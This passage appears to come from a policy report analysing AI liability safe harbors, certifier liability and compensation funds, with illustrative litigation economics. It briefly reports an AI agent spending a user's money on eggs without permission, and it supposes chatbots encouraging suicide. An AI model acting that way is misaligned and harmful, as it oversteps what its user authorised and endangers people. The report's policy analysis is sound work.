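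A weak presumption of care would leave discovery much as it is. Under Ohio's presumption, the family would also have to investigate the certifier. They would need its file as well as the developer's, and perhaps an expert on what the certifier would have done if the developer had told it more. Near-total immunity would make discovery cheaper because a judge could limit it to whether the certificate was valid and whether the developer intended the harm, but the family might then never see the safety tests.

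### Summary judgment and trial

The designs differ most when the developer asks for summary judgment. SB 813's spring 2025 amendment would have added little to what the family must prove, but their lawyer would have to allow for disputes over the presumption and for a summary judgment motion filed before the family had the important documents. Suppose these risks lower the chance of winning to 38 percent and raise the costs to $700,000.

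Ohio's bill would require clear and convincing proof of the listed misconduct and its role in the death. The plaintiff would presumably have to prove the ordinary claim as well. Suppose the chance of winning falls to 10 percent and the costs rise to $900,000.

In the committee's first example, though, the family might still recover from the fleet company under Ohio's rule, even if it could not recover from a developer that was merely careless. A fleet company that noticed serious safety problems and sent the vehicles out anyway may well have been reckless, and recklessness is on the list.

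At trial, a higher standard of fault can defeat a plaintiff who has good evidence of carelessness. Since 2003, Texas has required patients who sue emergency room doctors to prove "willful and wanton" negligence. The Texas Tribune (2010) described the case of Jennifer McCreedy, who was left permanently disabled after an emergency room put her badly broken ankle in a splint and sent her home. The doctor in charge testified that he should have seen her himself, called the orthopedic surgeon and read her charts more closely, although he stood by the decision to discharge her. The jury found in his favor in less than an hour.

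### What the lawyer and the family can expect

The table also includes three other designs: a rule that requires clear and convincing evidence of ordinary negligence, the near-total immunity in SB 813's first version, and a $500,000 cap on noneconomic damages. The figures are based on the assumptions that immunity would end the case quickly and that $4 million of the family's $5 million loss is noneconomic.

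| Design (all figures illustrative) | Damages if the family wins | Chance of winning | Lawyer's costs | Lawyer's expected result | Family's expected recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safe harbor | $5 million | 40% | $600,000 | $200,000 profit | $1.2 million |
| Weak presumption of care | $5 million | 38% | $700,000 | $60,000 profit | $1.14 million |
| Clear and convincing evidence of negligence | $5 million | 25% | $700,000 | $200,000 loss | Nothing; no lawyer takes the case |
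| Ohio-style presumption | $5 million | 10% | $900,000 | $700,000 loss | Nothing; no lawyer takes the case |
| Near-total immunity | $5 million | 1% | $100,000 | $80,000 loss | Nothing; no lawyer takes the case |
| Cap on noneconomic damages | $1.5 million | 40% | $600,000 | $360,000 loss | Nothing; no lawyer takes the case |

The weak presumption reduces the family's expected recovery by only 5 percent, but it reduces the lawyer's expected profit by 70 percent. If the case were slightly weaker, it would no longer be worth taking, and the family would recover nothing. The cap has a similar effect, because it leaves the family with $1.5 million only if a lawyer is willing to sue for that amount.

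A rich family could avoid some of these results by paying its own costs. If it had to prove negligence by clear and convincing evidence, its claim would be worth $1.25 million before costs of $700,000, so suing would still make sense. Under the Ohio-style presumption, the claim would be worth $500,000 but cost $900,000 to bring, so suing would not make financial sense under any fee arrangement.

### Changing the assumptions

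The result for the weak presumption is sensitive to the lawyer's fee. If the lawyer charged one third instead of 40 percent, the expected profit with no safe harbor would be about $67,000. The weak presumption would turn that into a loss of about $67,000, so this family would find no lawyer either.

The size of the loss matters just as much. At a 40 percent fee, a lawyer breaks even on damages of $3.75 million with no safe harbor, about $4.6 million with the weak presumption and $22.5 million with the Ohio-style one. A family with a $4 million claim could therefore find a lawyer today but not under the weak presumption. Families with claims below $3.75 million already cannot find one, so neither presumption changes their access to a lawyer.

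A lawyer could also take an Ohio-style case and drop it early if the evidence was poor. Suppose it costs $200,000 to obtain and study the certifier's file through discovery, and there is a 20 percent chance that the file contains evidence of misconduct. If it does, pursuing the case costs another $700,000 and gives the family a 50 percent chance of winning. The lawyer would still expect to lose $140,000 and would refuse the case. But if the bill gave the family the file at the start, and studying it cost only $20,000, the lawyer would expect a $40,000 profit. The case would be no stronger, with a 10 percent overall chance of success, but the family's expected recovery would rise from nothing to $300,000.

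Families can also share costs. Suppose 20 families sue over the same chatbot, and $800,000 of the $900,000 cost of each case is for evidence they all need. The total cost would be $2.8 million against expected fees of $4 million, so the cases would be worth bringing together. But the same evidence would probably decide them all, so a law firm would have to accept a 90 percent chance of losing $2.8 million. Strong protection is hardest on victims of isolated accidents, possibly including the pedestrian, because they have no one to share costs with.

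### How lawyers choose cases

Lawyers turn away many of the people who ask for help. In a Wisconsin study by Herbert Kritzer, the least selective group of lawyers accepted 52 percent of cases and the most selective accepted 10 percent, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison. *The Economics of Plaintiff-Side Personal Injury Practice* (Hyman, Black and Silver, 2015) estimated that one large firm received 517,000 calls from potential clients, of which about 39,000, or fewer than 8 percent, led to a payment. Many of the other callers presumably had no valid claim, so these figures do not measure how many people with valid claims went without a lawyer.

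In *Do Noneconomic Damages Caps and Attorney Fee Limits Reduce Access to Justice*, Garber, Greenberg and colleagues (2009) asked 965 plaintiffs' lawyers about hypothetical malpractice cases that all had merit. The lawyers were more willing to take a case when its expected fee per hour was higher. Hyman and colleagues report that half of the surveyed lawyers charged a flat contingency fee of 40 percent, but that the usual fee at the firms in their own study was one third.

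*Uncovering the Silent Victims* (Shepherd, 2014) reports a 2012 online survey that included 259 lawyers who represented malpractice plaintiffs. About 77 percent rejected more than 90 percent of the cases they screened, and half gave low damages or high expense as their main reason. The median minimum damages for which they would take a case were $250,000 with a 95 percent chance of winning, $500,000 with a 51 percent chance and $1 million with a 25 percent chance. Nearly a fifth would refuse a case with a 25 percent chance whatever the damages.

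These answers fit the simple model well. At the survey's average fee of 36 percent for jury awards, all three thresholds give an expected fee of roughly $90,000, close to the $97,000 that Shepherd's respondents typically spent on a case they won at trial. The survey has weaknesses, since the lawyers volunteered, nobody knows the response rate, and a healthcare company supplied the survey tool and contact lists. But the pattern would be hard to explain unless lawyers were weighing expected fees against costs.

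The same numbers suggest that the example's cost figures may be too high. If an AI case cost only $97,000, the Ohio-style presumption would leave an expected fee of $200,000, and some lawyers would take the case. The survey's figure covers litigation expenses and presumably excludes the lawyer's time, and a dispute over how a developer trained and tested a model should cost more than most malpractice cases. Still, anyone using this method should ask lawyers on both sides what AI cases have cost so far, because the answer could change the conclusion.

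Emergency care in Georgia offers a rough check on the 10 percent chance of winning. In many emergency cases, the state requires clear and convincing evidence of gross negligence (Stein 2013), which is close to Ohio's combination of higher standards of fault and proof. About two years after the change, EP Monthly, a magazine for emergency physicians, reported that lawsuits had fallen dramatically and that doctors were winning more than 90 percent of them. The magazine gave no source, but if the figure is right, 10 percent may be too high, because plaintiffs won less often than that even though their lawyers had presumably kept only the best cases.

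The Texas evidence is more mixed. Connie Spears lost both legs after an emergency room sent her home with an undiagnosed blood clot, and one lawyer after another told her she had a great case, but not in Texas. Yet lawyers did bring such cases. Jon Opelt, whose organization supports the Texas law, counted 799 suits against emergency room doctors between late 2003 and the end of 2008. About a fifth of them, 163, led to payouts, which averaged $193,000. Payouts that small would not justify costs anywhere near $900,000.

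A preliminary study cited by The Texas Tribune found that malpractice claims of all kinds in Texas fell by 60 percent between 2003 and 2007. The law that set the standard for emergency rooms also capped noneconomic damages, so the study cannot show how much of the fall came from the standard. In Shepherd's survey, lawyers named such caps more often than any other reform as a reason they had become less willing to take cases. A teenager whom a chatbot encouraged to kill himself would probably have had no income to lose, so a cap on noneconomic damages could leave his parents unable to find a lawyer.

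### Settlement leverage

Most claims end in a settlement, so the family's bargaining position matters more than its chance of winning a verdict. Suppose the developer would spend $2 million on its defense and, with no safe harbor, would expect to pay another $2 million in damages. Its expected cost of going to trial is then $4 million. The family and its lawyer together expect to receive $1.4 million from a trial after costs. Any settlement between $1.4 million and $4 million would leave both sides better off than going to trial.

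Under the Ohio-style presumption, a trial would still cost the developer an expected $2.5 million. But the developer knows that the other side would lose an expected $400,000 by continuing, so it can refuse to pay and wait for the family's lawyer to give up. The family then loses the settlement it would probably have received.

A developer that refuses to settle now takes a serious risk. Tesla rejected a proposal to settle the Florida case for $60 million, and a jury then returned a verdict of about $243 million against it, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Rejected $60M Settlement Before Losing $243M Autopilot Verdict* (2025). Punitive damages made up $200 million of the total. The verdict may not stand. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked a federal appeals court to throw it out or reduce the punitive damages, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026)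 reported. But other defendants now have to consider it when a family offers to settle.

### Documents and public findings

When a lawyer declines a case, nobody can demand the developer's internal documents. The family may never learn why their relative died, and later victims cannot build on what a lawsuit would have uncovered. A certifier may have seen some of the same records, but it can keep its findings private unless the bill requires disclosure.

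The public loses only some of this information under a safe harbor, however, because much of what plaintiffs discover stays secret anyway. Companies often ask for a protective order, which forbids the parties to share what they learn in discovery. *Secrecy by Stipulation* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2024) studied 2.2 million federal cases from 2005 to 2014 and estimated that judges granted 95 to 97 percent of joint requests for these orders. More than half of the judges with at least 25 such requests never refused one. The formal rule for sealing court records is stricter, but a newer study by Nora Freeman Engstrom and others, described in *Court-Sealed Documents* (2026), questions whether courts follow it.

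Brooke Melton's case shows that discovery can uncover a defect without making it public. Melton, a 29-year-old nurse, died after her Chevrolet Cobalt stalled on a Georgia highway. Her parents sued General Motors and learned through discovery that the car had a defective ignition switch, that some people at the company had long known about it, and that GM had quietly replaced the part in newer cars. A 2011 protective order stopped the parents from warning other drivers, and more people died before GM recalled 2.6 million vehicles in 2014.

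The public can learn from a verdict that a jury heard the evidence and found the company at fault. Strong protection would make verdicts harder to interpret, because an Ohio jury that found for a certified developer might believe that the developer had been careful, or only that the family had not proved misconduct clearly enough.

### Who bears the loss

The California committee's staff objected that immunity makes injured people "absorb losses for which they are not responsible." This objection holds even if certification works well. Suppose certified vehicles kill half as many pedestrians. The people who are spared benefit greatly, but the families of those still killed through someone's carelessness lose their claims. A customer who lost a claim might at least have received a cheaper or better product in return, but the pedestrian never chose the vehicle and may not have known it was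 certified.

Supporters can reply that current law leaves most victims with nothing. Shepherd cites research suggesting that medical negligence injures about 1 percent of hospital patients and that fewer than 2 percent of them file claims. In the example, a family with $1 million in damages already has no lawyer, so the Ohio-style presumption would take nothing from it in practice. Families with large claims and good evidence have the most to lose.

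Supporters also argue that a clear standard could shorten cases, but whether this would help victims depends on the design. Immunity shortens a case by ending it in the developer's favor, while a weak presumption would shorten very few cases. Ohio's list could narrow the dispute, but a family that proves an item on it only removes the developer's protection and must still prove its claim. California's 2026 audit rule might save the family some of the expense of proving a problem an audit had already found.

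To help people who now recover nothing, the law would have to treat proof that the developer broke the standard as establishing negligence, as well as presuming due care when the developer proves it met the standard. The family would also need the certifier's file at the start. Suppose the file costs $20,000 to study and shows a violation in 35 percent of cases. If it shows a violation, the family has to prove only causation and damages, which costs $200,000 and succeeds 70 percent of the time. If it shows none, the family drops the case.

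On these assumptions, a lawyer could expect a small profit of $8,000 from a $1 million claim, and that family's expected recovery would rise from nothing to $147,000. The expected recovery of the family with the $5 million claim would fall from $1.2 million today to $735,000. A legislature could reasonably defend such a rule as shifting recovery from families with large claims to families with smaller ones. It could not defend the Ohio-style presumption in the same way, because in this example the family with the large claim would lose its entire expected recovery without any gain to the family with the smaller claim.

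## Finding other sources of compensation

If a safe harbor stops an injured person from recovering damages from the developer, she might still get compensation from the deployer, the certifier, an insurer or a public fund. To compare these sources, a legislature should ask who would qualify, what they would have to prove, how much they would receive and how soon, and where the money would come from.

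### Deployers

Injured plaintiffs can get compensation from the deployer instead of the developer only under a bill that leaves the deployer liable, such as SB 813 as amended in spring 2025.

Even a deployer that the safe harbor does not protect is usually liable only for its own negligence. The fleet company that ignored serious safety problems was clearly negligent. But if the vehicle had a hidden fault that only the developer could have found, the fleet company was probably not negligent, and the pedestrian's family would get nothing from it. California also holds retailers strictly liable for defective products, but the fleet company uses its vehicles and does not sell them.

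The family of the chatbot user may have no separate deployer to sue, because a company that builds a chatbot and offers it to the public is both developer and deployer. A bill that protects only developers should specify whether such a company keeps its protection when it is sued for something it did as a deployer, such as ignoring user complaints.

A liable deployer may also owe only part of the loss. When several parties share the blame for an injury in California, each can be made to pay all the economic damages but only its own share of the noneconomic damages. In the running example, the pedestrian's family has lost $5 million, of which $4 million is noneconomic. If jurors put 40 percent of the blame on the fleet company and 60 percent on the developer, the fleet company would owe the $1 million in economic damages plus 40 percent of the $4 million, or $2.6 million. The California Supreme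 Court has let jurors assign a share of the blame to an employer that the law protects from suit, so they could probably assign one to a protected developer too, unless the bill ruled that out.

Many deployers could not pay even that much. Doctors commonly carry malpractice insurance of about $1 million per claim, and a small shop with an AI sales agent may have far less. A deployer that has also promised by contract to cover the developer's losses may have little left for anyone else. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, includes a finding that frontier developers routinely use contracts with other businesses to shield themselves.

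A legislature could require deployers to carry insurance. California already makes companies show that they can pay $5 million before they test self-driving vehicles on public roads. That amount would fully compensate one family like the pedestrian's, but not the victims of a bus crash.

### Suing the certifier

The most useful rule for a claim against a certifier is section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an older edition of the influential summary of tort law, which California courts follow. It applies to someone who provides a service to a client and should recognize that the service is necessary to protect other people. If he is careless and someone suffers physical harm as a result, he can be liable on any one of three grounds:

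- his carelessness increased the risk of harm;
- he had taken on a duty that his client owed to the victim;
- the client or the victim relied on his work.

Suppose the certifier carelessly overlooked the fault in the self-driving system. The pedestrian's family would find the first ground difficult to establish because the certifier did not create the fault. The family could argue that the vehicle would never have reached the road without a certificate, but certification under these bills is voluntary. The second ground depends on whether the certifier took over the developer's safety testing or only added another check. The third looks more promising. The pedestrian had probably never heard of the certifier, but the developer that hired it would have relied on it if the developer canceled its own tests because it expected the certifier to find any problems.

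The family would have to prove this by a preponderance of the evidence, using documents that the certifier and developer hold. Section 324A also covers only physical harm, so a customer who lost savings because an AI agent gave them away would need another legal theory.

People who bought a product because of its seal may be able to recover from the organization that issued the seal. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a California case, a woman bought shoes that carried the Good Housekeeping seal, slipped on a vinyl floor and was injured. She alleged that the shoes were dangerously slippery and that Hearst, the magazine's publisher, had given them its seal without testing them properly. The Court of Appeal let her sue for negligent misrepresentation, but not strict liability, because Hearst had presented itself as an expert and used the seal for its own profit. A parent who chose a chatbot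 because it displayed a safety certificate could make a similar argument, but the family of a pedestrian harmed by a certified AI system could not, because the pedestrian did not rely on the certificate.

Litigation over French breast implants shows how uncertain and slow claims against certifiers can be. The manufacturer, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), secretly filled implants with cheap industrial silicone. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, and PIP went bankrupt. Many of the several hundred thousand women with PIP implants sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland, the German certifier whose approval of PIP's quality system had allowed the company to sell implants throughout the European Union.

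In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that a certifier had to act if it saw evidence that a device might break the rules, but had no general duty to make surprise inspections, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. The court left national courts to decide whether patients could recover damages, and they disagreed. Germany's highest civil court rejected one patient's claim that year. In France, a trial court held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeals court reversed that in 2015, and the country's highest court revived the claims in 2018. The Paris Court of Appeal found the certifier negligent in 2021, 11 years after the fraud came to light.

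Surprise inspections might have exposed PIP, which hid the industrial silicone when it expected inspectors. A drafter who wants certifiers to be a source of compensation should therefore state what they must check, including whether they must test a system without warning. Otherwise the first injured people will spend years litigating what certifiers were required to do.

### How the AI bills treat certifiers

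The California Senate Judiciary Committee found that under SB 813's first version, the only penalty for certifiers, however serious their misconduct, was losing their designation. The bill may also have accidentally protected them from lawsuits, because any defendant could use the defense it created. A certifier that carelessly approved a dangerous vehicle could have used its own certificate as a defense. The spring 2025 amendment fixed this by limiting the presumption to suits against developers.

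The Ohio General Assembly's HB 628 has the same flaw. Any defendant can invoke its presumption, including a certifier, yet the bill contains no rule on certifiers' liability and does not require them to carry insurance. Most of the misconduct that rebuts the presumption consists of misleading or disobeying a certifier, so those grounds would rarely apply when the certifier is the defendant. In practice, an injured person would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the certifier was at least reckless. Adding one sentence to exclude certifiers from the presumption would fix this.

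The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, would require the largest AI developers to hire a licensed certifier and would make the certifier immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. A catastrophe is a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out on its own, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

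A plaintiff can recover from the certifier only for death or serious physical injury that results from the certifier's willful misconduct, which she must prove by clear and convincing evidence. No one can recover from the certifier for property damage. The plaintiff gets no discovery until the certifier has had a chance to seek dismissal and the court has ruled. A certifier that followed the act's requirements and the government's recommendations cannot be found to have committed willful misconduct.

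There is a reasonable argument for this immunity. A certifier that charges $2 million for an assessment can't accept the risk of a billion-dollar judgment, and no insurer is likely to cover it. If the law exposed certifiers to such claims, there might be no certifiers. The act also leaves developers open to ordinary injury suits, so victims can still sue the most important defendant.

The danger is in combining federal immunity for certifiers with a state safe harbor. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing certain new obligations on developers, but Ohio's presumption might survive because its program is voluntary. Victims of a catastrophe could then face that presumption if they sued the developer and federal immunity if they sued the certifier.

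Compulsory insurance for certifiers would be better than full immunity. A bill could require each certifier to carry, say, $50 million of coverage and limit its liability for negligence to that amount. The EU's rules for medical devices required certifiers such as TÜV Rheinland to have liability insurance. Coverage of $50 million would pay ten families with losses of $5 million each, which is enough for a few fatal accidents but would cover very little of the losses from an epidemic.

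### Two federal compensation programs

A public fund can pay injured people without determining who was careless. The United States has two such funds for medical products, and their results have been very different.

Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986. An injured person files a petition against the Secretary of Health and Human Services, and judicial officers called special masters decide it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026). A second program, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, began with a 2005 law that protects the makers of products used in emergencies such as pandemics. Nearly all of its claims concern COVID-19 products. The older program does not cover COVID-19 vaccines, as CBS News' *Why the COVID vaccine isn't part of an injury compensation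 court* explains.

The figures in the table come from *Data & Statistics* (2026) and *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026), published by HRSA, the federal agency that administers both programs.

| | Vaccine program, August 1, 2026 | Countermeasures program, June 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims filed | 30,096 | 14,760 |
| Claims decided | 26,670 | 8,004 |
| Found eligible for payment | 13,310 | 149 |
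| Claims paid | 13,283 | 90 |
| Claims pending | About 3,400 | 6,756 |
| Proof that the product caused the injury | Presumed for listed injuries; otherwise more likely than not | A listed injury, or "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" |
| Deadline | Three years from first symptoms, or two years from death | One year from use of the product |
| Pain and suffering | Up to $250,000 | None |
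| Claimant's lawyer | The program usually pays, even if the claim fails | The claimant pays |
| Source of money | A tax on each vaccine dose | Money that Congress appropriates |

Of the claims each program has decided, the vaccine program found half eligible and the countermeasures program fewer than 2 percent. Scientific doubt about the injuries explains only part of this gap. The countermeasures program denied 7,855 claims, 73 percent of them because the claimant missed the deadline or did not submit the required medical records. People who cannot afford a lawyer are probably more likely to make either mistake.

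The countermeasures program has also been slow. *COVID-19*, a review by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that by June 2024 the program had decided only a quarter of the claims it had received. The program decided about 4,500 more over the next two years but found only 57 of them eligible.

The vaccine program has also paid more per claimant, an average of roughly $378,000 and about $5 billion in total. Wayne Rohde, who has written two books about the vaccine program, reports in *Another C19 vax death compensated by CICP* (2026) that the 60 people the countermeasures program had paid for COVID-19 claims received an average of $124,000, or about $7.4 million in total. Some earlier payments were tiny, including $30.93 to a person who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a serious nerve disorder, after a swine flu vaccine, according to HRSA's *Data as of April 1, 2025* (2025). The countermeasures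 program covers only what health insurance and other sources leave unpaid.

The vaccine program solves the problem that defeated many of the families in the earlier examples, because a lawyer can take a modest or doubtful case without risking the firm's money. The program has made more than 6,300 payments to lawyers in dismissed cases, averaging about $22,000 each. But an average petition takes two to three years, and the program's legal costs are rising. Over the program's life, claimants have received 89 percent of what it paid out, close to the 85 percent that Ball cites. In the 2025 fiscal year, they received only 69 percent, and lawyers received the rest.

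A compensation program that pays claimants' lawyers and doesn't require proof of fault can attract claims with weak evidence of causation. The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program dismissed more than 4,300 petitions in fiscal years 2011 and 2012, after special masters rejected test cases that blamed vaccines for autism.

Both compensation programs come with legal protection for manufacturers. Someone injured by a vaccine must first file a claim with the vaccine program, but she can reject its decision and bring some kinds of lawsuit. Someone injured by a pandemic product can generally sue the manufacturer only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. The FRONTIER Act takes its definition of willful misconduct from the law covering pandemic products, but leaves out that law's compensation fund.

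### How Price-Anderson pays for nuclear accidents

Congress wrote the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 for nuclear accidents too large for one company to pay for. A plant's operator must buy the largest liability policy available, currently about $500 million. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million for each large reactor it runs. With some 95 reactors, the policy and these contributions provide about $16 billion, and the act limits the industry's liability to that total. Congress has promised to consider further compensation if the damage is greater, but it has not promised to pay. After a serious release of radiation, operators give up most of their defenses, so victims do not have to prove negligence.

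Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. No accident has required money from the pool, so nobody knows how smoothly it would work.

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) note that the limit on liability does not limit the damage an accident can do. They still see the act as a model for AI, because a cap could persuade frontier developers to adopt rigorous safety standards voluntarily. The history only partly supports this. The cap helped persuade private companies to build reactors, but those companies also needed a federal license and would have had to follow the safety rules even without the cap.

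An AI pool would also have far fewer contributors. Suppose six frontier developers each agreed to pay up to $2 billion after an accident. The pool would provide $12 billion, or $10 billion if the developer responsible went bankrupt. That would cover a $1 billion disaster, but only about 1 percent of the $1 trillion epidemic in the earlier example. Developers might also object to paying for a rival's mistake, although sharing the cost would give each of them a reason to want the others inspected.

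### Proposals for AI

Two writers proposed or explored no-fault compensation for AI in 2025. One of them, Haykel (2025), compares ordinary liability, immunity in exchange for audits and disclosure, and no-fault compensation in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. He thinks the hard part is combining these policies. A safe harbor with a compensation fund would be one such combination.

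*Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (Tran, 2025) proposes a state-backed compensation fund, modeled on vaccine programs, for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under supervision and with temporary exemptions from some laws. Tran worries that a company can follow every rule of the sandbox and still injure someone, who may then wait a long time for too little money. People injured by certified systems would be in much the same position, and the argument for public money is at least as strong when the state has also restricted their right to sue.

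AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that a certifier chosen by the developer has a conflict of interest, and that the law should require liability insurance instead, because an insurer loses its own money if it misjudges a risk. Supporters of certification often cite Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark appears on billions of products, but the article points out that Underwriters Laboratories began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed honest assessments of electrical equipment.

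Compulsory liability insurance would not replace the compensation that victims lose under a safe harbor, however. A liability policy pays what the policyholder legally owes, so if the bill frees a careless developer from owing anything, the insurer owes nothing either. Insurance can help victims under a cap on damages, because the developer still owes money up to the cap. The SAFETY Act, which protects sellers of anti-terrorism technology, combines required insurance with such a cap. If a safe harbor protects developers more than a cap would, the policy would have to pay injured people regardless of fault, and insurers would charge more for that.

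The Future of Life Institute wants developers to be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, the opposite of a safe harbor. It argues in a campaign paper that a single failure could cause more damage than any victim, deployer or insurer could absorb. If that is right, few developers could pay for such damage in full, even under strict liability.

The bills that offer developers the strongest protection would create no other source of compensation for the plaintiffs whose lawsuits they block. SB 813's first version, Ohio's HB 628, the Illinois disclosure bill and the federal RISE Act would create no compensation fund and would not require developers to buy insurance. Ohio's bill would collect fees from certifiers, but the state could spend them only on running the program.

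### What an AI fund would need

A fund must define the injuries it covers, starting with death and serious physical injury, since those are the claims a safe harbor usually blocks. Small financial losses should be refunded directly rather than handled through a petition to a special master. Haykel describes one such loss, in which an OpenAI agent spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission. If uncertified developers remain fully liable, the fund should cover only certified systems, and it would then need a public register of those systems so that families could find out where to apply.

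The rule on causation will be harder to write. The fund could presume causation whenever a certified system was driving at the time of a crash, but it could not presume that a chatbot caused every suicide among its users. The US suicide rate is about 14 per 100,000 people a year, so 100 million ordinary users would include about 14,000 suicides a year even if the chatbot had no effect.

The evidence would have to come from the conversations. The fund could presume causation if the chatbot encouraged suicide within, for example, 30 days of the death, and let the developer or the fund's administrator show that something else caused the death. Ketan Ramakrishnan's tests for a clear malfunction, which he designed for negligence suits, could help define other entries on a list of such presumptions. Developers should have to hand over the logs promptly, or families will lose valid claims for lack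 of records, as many people have in the countermeasures program. The deadline for claims should run from the day a family learns that an AI system was involved.

Developers would probably pay for the fund through a levy, and their savings from fewer lawsuits suggest how large it could be. In the earlier illustration, 50 death claims cost a developer an expected $250 million, including $100 million for its own defense. Fifteen families would win $10 million each and keep $6 million after a 40 percent legal fee, while the other 35 would get nothing. If the developer paid the same $250 million into a fund, and 69 percent reached claimants as in the vaccine program's 2025 fiscal year, families would receive about $170 million, compared with the $90 million they would keep from the lawsuits. That could pay 340 families $500,000 each, before the cost of running the fund.

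Most families would do much better under that arrangement, but the 15 that would have won would do much worse. As a compromise, the vaccine program lets people decline an award and sue, but the more freely the law allows this, the less a developer gains from certification. A flat levy would charge careful and careless developers the same, so the legislature might want to raise it for companies whose systems cause more claims.

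Finally, someone has to pay the difference if claims exceed the levy. A fund that collected $250 million a year could not cover an accident that killed 1,000 people, even at $500,000 per death. The federal government could lend the fund the money and recover it from later levies, but a state would find that harder. For larger disasters, the bill could add a pool like Price-Anderson's. It should also specify what victims receive once the pool is empty: a reduced share of their losses, the right to sue the developer for the remainder, or money from taxpayers.

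## Predicting how the protection changes a developer's care

A compensation fund can pay injured people, but a legislature also needs to know whether a safe harbor would lead to more injuries or fewer. That depends on how much care a certifier would require compared with what developers would take without the protection.

### The deterrence objection

Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee argued that under SB 813's first version, a certified developer would have little economic reason to do more than its certificate required. The developer would have to pay for any extra testing, but not for the injuries that the testing could prevent. Staff predicted a "check-the-box" approach to safety. They wrote that SB 813 would set a ceiling on developers' care, whereas SB 1047, a 2024 bill on powerful AI models that the governor vetoed, would have set a floor.

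The coalition of consumer and children's advocates expected competition to make this worse, because a protected developer under business pressure could "recklessly cut corners" and rush an unsafe product to market. Staff had the same worry about competition among certifiers.

The objection assumes that developers would otherwise take more care than the certificate requires, but that may not be true. SB 813 required certifiers to verify "heightened care," which could be more than some developers take now.

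### Why regulation and liability can work better together

Steven Shavell, who also analyzed the judgment-proof problem, studied a similar question in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984). The paper compares a compulsory safety standard with liability for harm as ways of making companies careful. In the model, companies differ in how much harm an accident would do. Each company knows its own figure, but the regulator knows only how the figures vary across the industry, so it has to set one standard for everyone. The best single standard suits the average company, so it makes the safest companies spend too much on care and lets the most dangerous ones spend too little.

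Liability gives companies that could do more harm a stronger reason to take care, because they expect to pay more in damages. But companies still take too little care, because victims may not sue and a company may not be able to pay in full. If liability works reasonably well, the regulator does best by combining it with a minimum safety standard. The regulator can set that standard lower than it would need to without liability, and liability leads the more dangerous companies to exceed it.

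The working-paper version, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), gives a numerical example in which an accident does between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. With regulation alone, the best standard requires each company to spend $86.12 on care. If companies have $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90 percent of the time, the best standard falls to $70. Only companies that would do less than about $13,000 of harm need the standard to make them spend that much, and liability leads the rest to spend more. But if companies have $60,000 and victims sue half the time, the best standard is again $86.12, and liability doesn't lead any company to spend more than that.

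A full safe harbor replaces the combination of liability and regulation with regulation alone for every developer that joins. By Shavell's reasoning, this reduces developers' care unless liability was already very weak. His model generally supports the existing rule that compliance with regulation is not a complete defense.

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Shavell's companion paper, lists four factors that should decide the balance between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. For frontier AI, the first and last favor liability, because developers know the most about their own models and courts act only after someone is hurt. The other two favor regulation, because a developer may be unable to pay for a catastrophe and some victims will never know they have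 a claim. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that someone whose bank password a criminal stole with a model's help may not find out that AI was involved.

Shavell's standard is compulsory, but a developer can decline a safe harbor. Predicting a safe harbor's effect therefore requires a model in which the developer can decline it.

### A model with three levels of care

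All the figures in this example are invented. An accident would cause $100 million in harm. With no special care, which costs nothing, the chance of an accident is 10 percent. Certified care costs $2 million and leaves a 4 percent chance. Higher care costs $4 million and leaves a 1 percent chance. Adding the cost of care to the expected harm gives totals of $10 million, $6 million and $5 million, so higher care is best for society.

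The developer sees different totals because it expects to pay only a share of the harm, *s*. If it expects to pay half, *s* is 0.5. Without a safe harbor, its expected costs in millions of dollars are:

- 10*s* with no care;
- 2 + 4*s* with certified care;
- 4 + *s* with higher care.

The developer picks the cheapest level of care. Certified care is cheaper than no care when 2 + 4*s* < 10*s*, or *s* > 1/3. Higher care is cheaper than certified care when 4 + *s* < 2 + 4*s*, or *s* > 2/3.

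Full protection removes liability for any developer with a certificate. Certified care then costs 2 and higher care costs 4, so no developer chooses higher care. A developer without a certificate that takes no care still faces a cost of 10*s*. Developers will therefore seek a certificate only if 10*s* is more than 2, which means *s* is above 0.2.

| Share of harm the developer expects to pay | Care without protection | Care with protection | Expected harm | Victims' uncompensated loss at a sample value of *s* |
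|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | None | None, and no certificate | Stays at $10 million | $9 million either way (*s* = 0.1) |
| 0.2 to one third | None | Certified | Falls from $10 million to $4 million | Falls from $7.5 million to $4 million (*s* = 0.25) |
| One third to two thirds | Certified | Certified | Stays at $4 million | Rises from $2 million to $4 million (*s* = 0.5) |
| Above two thirds | Higher | Certified | Rises from $1 million to $4 million | Rises from $0.2 million to $4 million (*s* = 0.8) |

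The last column ignores legal fees and assumes that everything the developer pays reaches victims.

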